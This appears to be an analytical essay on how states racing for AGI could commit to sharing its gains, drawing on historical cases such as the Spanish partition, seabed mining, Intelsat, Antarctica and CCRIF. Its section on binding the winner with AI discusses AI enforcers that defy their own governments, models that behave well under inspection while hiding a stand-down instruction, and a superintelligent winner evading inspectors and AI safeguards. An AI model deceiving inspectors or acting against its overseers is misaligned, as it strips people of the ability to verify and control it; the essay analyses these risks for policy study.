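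*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that nuclear deterrence relies on a clear signal, which radar provides by detecting missiles in flight, whereas experts might argue for weeks about an AI violation. Plan A has no fixed procedure for settling such arguments, and either country might use its hold over the other's data centres in an unrelated quarrel. One of the scenario's authors replied that the plan's combination of transparency and mutual vulnerability would still improve on the status quo, and invited suggestions for a better procedure.

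Friedman sees a risk that vulnerable data centres would tempt a rival to strike first, especially during a false alarm. Unlike a submarine, a data centre in Mongolia can't survive a surprise attack and retaliate afterwards. Friedman also reports the scenario's own estimate of about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If a pool were no more reliable than that, a state with an even chance of winning the race would want a promise of about 7,000 of the 10,000 units to stop racing, and two such states could not both be promised that much.

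### A project that neither can leave

Under joint ownership, no separate winner has to hand over a share. In the joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose, for example, both states would already hold the working model and the chips to run it. The commitment problem is then that either partner might leave and take what it can.

Suppose the partners expect 5,000 units each, and one could seize a copy of the latest model and race alone. As with any even split, it would leave only if its chance of winning alone exceeded about 92% with logarithmic utility, or 70% with square-root utility. The design of the project determines that chance. A state that hosts all the data centres and employs most of the engineers might easily pass 70%. If each partner made parts that the other could not replace for years, neither would come close to 70%.

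Forethought compares this to the early European Union, whose members gradually merged trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, their currencies. One aim was to make them depend on one another so heavily that war became hard to imagine. That took decades, while an intelligence explosion could be over in months. The explosion could also end the partners' dependence on one another, if one of them used their jointly built AI to learn how to make the parts it lacked.

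### Binding the winner with AI

The remaining proposals use AI to take the decision away from the winner. Each state could give AI systems control over some of its forces or infrastructure and instruct them to carry out the treaty even if its government objected. If the government refused to pay, the systems would damage its assets until it lost more by refusing than by paying. They could also impose small penalties for small violations, unlike the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation after a first strike.

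Forethought worries that a victim might hesitate to retaliate. Automatic retaliation would address this, and Forethought's critique of Plan A suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval. But these systems might bomb a data centre by mistake. With logarithmic utility, even a 10% chance over the life of the treaty that a false alarm would leave both states with 1 unit would make an even split worth about 2,130 guaranteed units instead of 5,000.

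Each state would also have to be sure that its rival's system would obey the treaty. Inspectors could examine the code and weights, but a model might behave well under inspection and still contain a hidden instruction to stand down. Current methods for checking what a model will do cannot rule this out. To build an AI that would defy its own makers to uphold a treaty, a government would first have to solve much of the alignment problem.

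The two states could instead build an enforcer together. Forethought imagines an impartial military, controlled by AI systems that both states designed and strong enough to deter either from breaking the agreement. No such force has ever existed, partly because an army that could discipline great powers would be extremely valuable to capture. Forethought hopes that AI controllers could be easier to verify and harder to corrupt than human generals.

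The enforcer would have to grow as fast as the states it policed, since a force that could discipline a country with 10 units could not discipline one with 10,000. States that fear defeat could accept this. If the enforcer used 4,000 of the 10,000 units, each state would keep 3,000, thirty times what the race is worth to a state with logarithmic utility. With square-root utility, the race is worth 2,550, so the margin would be slim. If the enforcer's goals were flawed, both states would also face a force built to overpower them.

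Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is "more hopeful than not", partly because states could combine several methods. Two safeguards that each had a 60% chance of holding the winner to its promise would together have an 84% chance if they failed independently. In the table above, that increase would reduce what a state demands to stop racing from over 2,000 units to roughly 240. But a winner with superintelligence might get around the inspectors, the hostage chips and the treaty's AI systems all at once, so states should arrange for as many safeguards as possible to take effect before either state has superintelligence.

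## Earlier agreements to divide an uncertain prize

Nobody has built AGI, so nobody knows whether a winner would hand over half of the gains. But states have agreed to divide other things before they knew who would get them or what they were worth. The agreement most like a pool between great powers was over how to divide the Spanish empire, and it ended in war.

### The Spanish inheritance

In the 1690s Charles II of Spain was ill and childless. He also ruled much of Italy, the Spanish Netherlands (roughly modern Belgium) and a vast American empire. The families of Louis XIV of France and the Austrian emperor Leopold I both had strong claims to succeed him, and either would have dominated Europe if it had inherited everything. France had just fought England, the Dutch Republic and Austria for nine years. Louis and William III, who ruled England and led the Dutch, wanted to keep the Spanish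 succession from starting another war.

In October 1698 they agreed to give most of the empire to Joseph Ferdinand of Bavaria, a five-year-old whom none of the powers saw as a threat. Louis's son would get Naples, Sicily and some smaller territories, and Leopold's younger son, Archduke Charles, would get Milan. Joseph Ferdinand died four months later. Under a second treaty, signed in March 1700, the archduke would get Spain, its American empire and the Spanish Netherlands. Louis's son would get most of the Italian lands, including Milan, which was to be exchanged for Lorraine.

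Louis had given up a chance of the whole empire for a definite part of it, but Leopold refused to sign the treaty. The Spanish, who controlled the empire and whom nobody had consulted, would not accept any division of it. In October 1700 Charles II made a will that left all of it to Louis's grandson Philip. If the French turned it down, the whole empire would go to Archduke Charles. Charles II died on 1 November, and Louis accepted the will about two weeks later.

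By then the treaty no longer guaranteed Louis anything. If he had honored it, Spain and Austria would have held the whole empire between them, and he would have had to fight for the Italian lands with little hope of English or Dutch help. Suppose those lands were worth a fifth of the empire and France had a 60% chance of taking them. Louis's expected share would then have been 12% of the empire, so a risk-neutral king who expected war either way should have accepted the will if his family had more than a 12% chance of keeping everything. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why the agreement was easier to break when the signatories could not deliver France's share.

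Louis's decision did not immediately cause a general war. The Dutch and the English recognised Philip as king in early 1701. But Louis also sent troops into fortresses in the Spanish Netherlands that the Dutch relied on for their defence, and obtained trading privileges for French merchants. In September, England, the Dutch Republic and Leopold formed an alliance against him. The war lasted thirteen years, until 1714, and ended with the empire partitioned after all. Philip kept Spain and its American empire but gave up his claim to the French throne, while Austria gained the Spanish Netherlands, Milan, Naples and Sardinia.

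Only the other signatories could enforce the treaty, and only by going to war. They punished Louis for breaking it but failed to restore its terms.

Two states planning to share AGI could face a similar problem if a private company built it first. Like Charles II, the company would control a prize that others had already divided, and it could offer everything to one government. That government might accept, as Louis did, especially if it expected the company to go to its rival otherwise. This is another reason to bring the company into the pool beforehand. The first treaty also collapsed when one child died, which shows the danger of assigning particular assets to particular people.

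### Minerals on the deep seabed

Parts of the Pacific floor are covered in potato-sized nodules that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. In the 1960s some engineers predicted that mining them would become a huge industry. Only a few rich countries could hope to do it, and poorer countries feared that those few would take everything. In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly declared the international seabed and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, completed in 1982, provided for an International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the financial benefits.

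The convention also gave developing countries a claim to mining sites. A company that applies for a site has to propose an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value, and hand over its survey data. The Authority then chooses one part to reserve for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company the Authority would run. The applicant gets the other part.

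This resembles letting one child cut a cake and another choose the first slice. An applicant that divides the area unequally risks being left with the worse part, unless it can mislead the Authority. Suppose the two parts are really worth 80 and 20. If the data make them look equal and the Authority picks at random, the applicant gets 50 on average. But if the data make the poorer part look slightly better, the Authority will choose it and the applicant will keep the part worth 80. Two states could divide data centres in the same way, as long as the one choosing could inspect both halves.

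A reserved area is worth little to a country that can't mine it. For two other types of deposit, the Authority's later rules let an applicant offer the Enterprise a stake in its mine instead of a reserved area. The stake must be at least 20%, and the Enterprise gets half of it without payment.

The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the 1982 convention. The Reagan administration objected that miners might have to sell their technology to the Enterprise, that the Authority could limit production, and that member states would have to help finance the Enterprise's first mine. The convention also allowed a conference held years later to change the mining rules for every member by a three-quarters vote.

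By the early 1990s metal prices were lower than investors had hoped, and commercial mining looked far off. The convention was about to take effect with very few industrialised members. In July 1994 governments agreed to drop the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the duty to finance the Enterprise, which would start with joint ventures. The revision kept the reserved areas, guaranteed the largest economy a seat on the Authority's council and let groups of council members block decisions. Most industrialised countries then joined. The United States signed the revision, but the Senate has never approved the convention.

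The weaker countries therefore lost some of their gains before commercial mining had begun. The rich countries could insist on changes because the nodules were worthless without their money and machinery. The nodules had also come to seem less valuable, which probably made the concessions easier. Negotiators could not count on a similar decline with AGI, which would probably look more valuable as it approached.

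The United States also has its own deep-sea mining law. Congress passed it in 1980 as a temporary measure until an international treaty took over, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, which opposes the mining. The law set a tax of about 0.75% on the value of what American miners recovered, to fund sharing under a future treaty. The tax expired after ten years without raising anything, because nobody was mining. The rest of the law still allows American companies to apply for licences in international waters.

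Companies began using this route in earnest after President Trump ordered officials in April 2025 to speed up seabed permits. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary to explore and mine in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico. Other subsidiaries of the firm, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, had earlier obtained exploration rights from the Authority in reserved areas, so a mechanism meant to protect poor countries had also given a foreign company access.

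The process moved quickly in 2026. Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026) reported that a second company, Deep Sea Minerals, passed an early regulatory check in June. In August, The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026) announced that the American ocean agency had published the company's combined application to explore and mine. In September, Edstrom's *US Administration Targets Deepsea Mining Permits* (2026) reported that the government planned to start issuing permits within months.

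Later that month, the Center for Biological Diversity and another group sued the agency, arguing that it had certified an exploration application without letting the public see the relevant documents. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported on November 9 that the company expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December. The Authority has not yet authorised any commercial mining.

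The International Seabed Authority has no ships to stop an American vessel from mining. Its roughly 170 members could cancel contracts with companies that bypass it, or refuse to buy or process those companies' metals. Many members say the common-heritage rule binds every state, but the United States can reply that it never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The members' promises to one another do little to restrain a powerful state outside the agreement.

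### Intelsat and ownership by use

When states founded Intelsat in 1964, nobody knew whether satellites could carry telephone calls between continents at a profit, or which kind of satellite would work best. The United States had most of the technology and the rockets. Its partners, mainly other rich countries, wanted to share in the business without building a separate system. Together they planned to invest about $200 million.

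The founders set their shares by forecasting how much of the international telephone traffic suitable for satellites each country would have in 1968. An American company called Comsat got 61%, Western Europe 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia together 8.5%. Newcomers could take up to 17%, with every existing member giving up the same fraction of its share. Comsat would therefore keep at least

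61% × (1 − 0.17) = 50.6%.

Members voted in proportion to their shares. On important questions, a proposal needed the support of Comsat and of other members holding at least another 12.5 percent of the votes, so Comsat could block a decision but not make one alone. Comsat also managed the system.

In 1971 members agreed on permanent rules, which took effect in 1973. From then on each member's share depended on how much it actually used the satellites, with a minimum of 0.05%. Intelsat recalculated the shares every year, and members whose share had grown bought the difference from those whose share had shrunk. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the governing board. As other countries made more use of the system, the American share fell from over half to about a fifth by the end of the century.

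This formula kept ownership in line with use, which was fair in a shared utility, but it is the opposite of insurance, because a country whose economy collapsed would make fewer calls and lose part of its claim. If states divided AGI by how much computing each used, a state that fell behind would see its share shrink just when it needed protection. The original shares, which were fixed by a forecast, were closer to risk pooling. Recent designs for an international AGI project that borrow from Intelsat would need either fixed shares or shares that follow use.

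The United States accepted a smaller share partly because Intelsat became more useful as it grew. An American caller gained from every new country on the network, so excluding others would have reduced the value of what the United States owned. Some benefits of AGI, such as medical discoveries, may also grow as more countries share them, but military power does not.

Even so, the United States protected its lead where it could. In the 1970s it agreed to launch Symphonie, an experimental French and German satellite, only if the two countries did not use it commercially. That condition helped persuade Europeans to build their own rocket, Ariane. In 1984 President Reagan cleared the way for private American competitors to Intelsat, and in 2000 Congress threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it became a private company. It did so the following year, and its members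 received shares in the new company.

The members could take disputes to arbitration, but no tribunal could stop the United States from changing its mind about the arrangement itself. It did so after two decades, during which its partners had received what they were promised. By then the partners could also afford their own satellites, so the change cut none of them off.

### Frozen claims in Antarctica

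Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlap. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims in the 1950s but reserved the right to do so. In 1959 these nine countries and three others signed a treaty that left each country's legal position unchanged. While the treaty was in force, no signatory could make a new claim or do anything that would strengthen its case. The treaty also banned military bases and let each of the original members inspect any station at any time.

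The signatories of the Antarctic Treaty knew little about what lay under the ice, and the treaty contained no rules for mining. After 30 years, any member with full voting rights could call a conference to review how the treaty was working. Forethought suggests this provision arguably made the agreement possible. The 30 years ended in 1991, and no member has called one.

In 1988 governments completed a convention that would have regulated mining in Antarctica, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. In 1991 the Antarctic Treaty's members agreed to ban mining instead. The ban took effect in 1998 and has no expiry date. From 2048, any member with full voting rights can ask for a conference to review it. Lifting the ban would then require the consent of all 26 countries that had those rights in 1991, and binding rules for any mining that followed. But if a conference approved a change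 that did not take effect within three years, a country could withdraw from the ban.

The Antarctic Treaty is closer to a ban on AGI than to a pool, since no member received a share of anything. It has lasted for over six decades, but members have rarely had much to gain by breaking it, because drilling through moving ice thousands of miles from any market would be extremely expensive. If drilling became profitable, the old territorial disputes would still be unresolved.

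The United States and China could freeze their legal claims to resources in space on the same terms. Neither could then gain a better legal claim by arriving first, but one of them could still become strong enough to take the resources anyway. Inspectors in Antarctica can see whether a country is building a mine or a military base, but a country preparing to seize most of the solar system might do much of the work inside ordinary data centres and factories.

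### A pool that pays every year

The Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility, now called CCRIF SPC, is the only one of these arrangements that works like mutual insurance. Caribbean governments set it up in 2007, after Hurricane Ivan had left several of them without money for the first weeks of recovery. The World Bank helped develop it (World Bank, 2025). By July 2026 it had 39 members: 23 governments, 15 electricity and water companies, and a tourist attraction, according to *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover Individual System Summary Updates* (2026).

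Members buy policies each year against particular dangers, such as hurricanes, earthquakes or heavy rain. CCRIF estimates each government's loss by feeding measurements of the event into a computer model, without sending anyone to assess the damage. If the estimate is above a threshold in the policy, called the attachment point, CCRIF pays automatically, up to the policy's limit, which is at most $200 million.

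The event also has to be severe enough to be run through the model. According to a presentation published by ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region, a tropical cyclone must have winds above 39 miles per hour, and an earthquake must have a magnitude of at least 5.0 and cause measurable shaking. Rainfall must exceed a set amount over a large enough part of the country.

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025. Three days after the storm, CCRIF (2025) announced a payment of $70.8 million, the largest in its history. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Jamaica would receive another $21.1 million for rainfall. It also reported that CCRIF had sent the first $8 million of the hurricane payment by November 3 and was due to send the rest within ten days.

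| Event | Recipient | CCRIF payment |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Beryl, July 2024 | Grenada's government | $44.0 million |
| Hurricane Beryl, July 2024 | Jamaica | $26.6 million |
| Heavy rain, November 2024 | Panama | $26.7 million |
| Heavy rain, June 2025 | Guatemala | None |
| Hurricane Melissa, October 2025 | Jamaica | $91.9 million |
| Earthquake, October 2026 | Panama | $17.4 million |

Guatemala received no payout in June 2025 because the estimated loss was below the attachment point (CCRIF, *Covered Area Rainfall Events*, 2025). The Panamanian earthquake had a magnitude of 7.7 (Hayes, *CCRIF SPC to pay US$17.4m to Panama after magnitude 7.7 earthquake*, 2026).

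The automatic trigger leaves little to dispute, but a payment can be much higher or lower than the real loss, which insurers call basis risk. CCRIF (2015) accepts this risk in return for speed. It points out that a government doesn't lose its payment by protecting its buildings, because the model doesn't include precautions taken after the policy begins. The payments are meant only for the first stage of recovery. CCRIF covered about 1% of the estimated $8.8 billion of physical damage that Hurricane Melissa did in Jamaica.

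A treaty on AGI could also use an automatic trigger, such as a rule that payments begin when one state has three times as much computing power as the other. That would avoid a dispute over who had won. But a state could be far ahead in a way the measure missed, just as Guatemala could suffer a severe flood that the rainfall index rated as minor.

CCRIF's members are close together, so one storm can hit several of them. To protect itself, the facility buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, from companies outside the region. CCRIF's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) gives the terms for its four largest groups of policies:

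| Group of policies | Total of all policy limits | CCRIF pays the first | Reinsurers pay the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean hurricanes and earthquakes | $935 million | $34 million | $201 million |
| Caribbean rainfall | $149 million | $17 million | $46 million |
| Central American hurricanes and earthquakes | $104 million | $5 million | $45 million |
| Central American rainfall | $42 million | $4 million | $30.5 million |

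Caribbean governments and the tourist attraction claimed about $61 million for hurricanes that year, so on these terms reinsurers would have paid about $27 million of that. CCRIF as a whole paid out $122 million and collected about $62 million in premiums.

The year was even worse for Central American rainfall. Guatemala, Panama and Honduras together received $37.7 million, about $3 million more than CCRIF and its reinsurers had set aside, so the facility's other funds would have had to cover the difference. CCRIF had estimated a roughly 1 in 700 chance per year of claims large enough to use up that cover. Either its members were very unlucky or the model underestimated how often they would need help at the same time.

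If every policy had paid its full limit that year, CCRIF would have owed its members about $1.27 billion, and its planned cover would have met about $412 million of that. Its reserves stood at $141 million in May 2026, according to the *Natural Catastrophes* summary. CCRIF can promise its members much more than it holds because they are spread from Bermuda to Panama, and no single storm hits them all.

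After the losses of 2024, CCRIF told members it would raise premiums for hurricanes and earthquakes by 10% to cover more expensive reinsurance. World Bank grants pay part of the reinsurance bill for some policies. Trinidad Guardian's *CCRIF moves to tackle Caribbean insurance crisis* (2026) reports that the facility wants a regional reinsurance company by 2030 and will decide in May 2027 whether to go ahead. Members are still buying more cover, as Willard's *CCRIF lifts parametric risk pool coverage another 14.5% to $1.8bn* reported in September 2026.

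CCRIF's members pay their premiums in advance, so it doesn't have to collect money from the lucky ones after a disaster. A company holds the money and has no reason to favour them over the member that was hit. If a reinsurer refused to pay, CCRIF could go to court, and the reinsurer would lose business. CCRIF says its reinsurers paid promptly and offered more cover for the next year.

### Size, permanence and the power to refuse

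The race for AGI differs from all five cases in ways that mostly make sharing harder.

| Agreement | Size of the prize | How permanent was the result? | Could the party that gained refuse to share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish partition | As large as a great power | Lasting, but a war changed it | Yes, at the cost of war |
| Seabed mining | Small so far | Other sites remain open | A state that never joined can |
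| Intelsat | Small beside members' economies | Annual changes in shares | Partly, and less as others built rockets |
| Antarctica | Unknown | Claims frozen, not settled | Nobody has gained anything yet |
| CCRIF | Up to $200 million per policy | New policies every year | No, since members pay in advance |
| AGI, standard example | A thousand times what each state has today | Possibly permanent | Probably |

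CCRIF can collect premiums in advance because they are small compared with government budgets. Even the record payout to Jamaica was worth less than half a percent of the country's annual output. States racing for AGI, by contrast, own far too little today to pay in advance.

States racing for AGI could not buy reinsurance either. CCRIF passes its worst losses to investors in London or Zurich, who are unaffected by a Caribbean hurricane. The loser of an AGI race might need thousands of units when everyone but the winner had very little left. An insurer able to pay would have to be the winner itself or strong enough to keep the winner from taking its assets.

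If an advantage is permanent, other states have no later chance to punish or reward the state that holds it. Intelsat's members met every year, and a government that behaved badly over satellites still needed the others' cooperation on much else. After the agreement failed in 1700, Louis XIV's rivals were strong enough to fight him for more than a decade, and by the end France was nearly exhausted. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have no such rivals, so enforcement would be harder after a completed race for AGI than it was even in 1700.

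Some differences favour a pool for AGI. The partition treaties left out two of the parties that mattered most, whereas a treaty between the United States and China could include every serious contender, at least for now. Seabed miners gain little from one another's success, but the winner of an AGI race might avoid a catastrophe by having agreed to share. The winner might also hardly miss the share it gave up, while Louis would have lost provinces he badly wanted.

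Five chosen cases can't show how often such agreements succeed, and it isn't even clear how many of these five did. CCRIF has kept its promises. Louis broke his promises, Intelsat worked for decades before its leading member changed course, and nobody has yet faced a strong temptation to break the Antarctic Treaty. The number of successes might be anywhere from one to four, depending on how strictly success is defined.

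Even if we count three of the five agreements as successes and treat the five as a random sample of all such agreements, the standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. In the standard example, a state with square-root utility that would keep its own promise should sign an even split only if its rival has at least a 42% chance of keeping its promise. The interval includes rates well below and well above 42%, so it would not settle whether the state should sign.

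The cases are also a biased sample. They are well known because they worked unusually well or failed dramatically, and they leave out every deal that governments discussed but never signed. Only the Spanish partition involved a single great prize that one side could keep, and one case is not enough to calculate a success rate.
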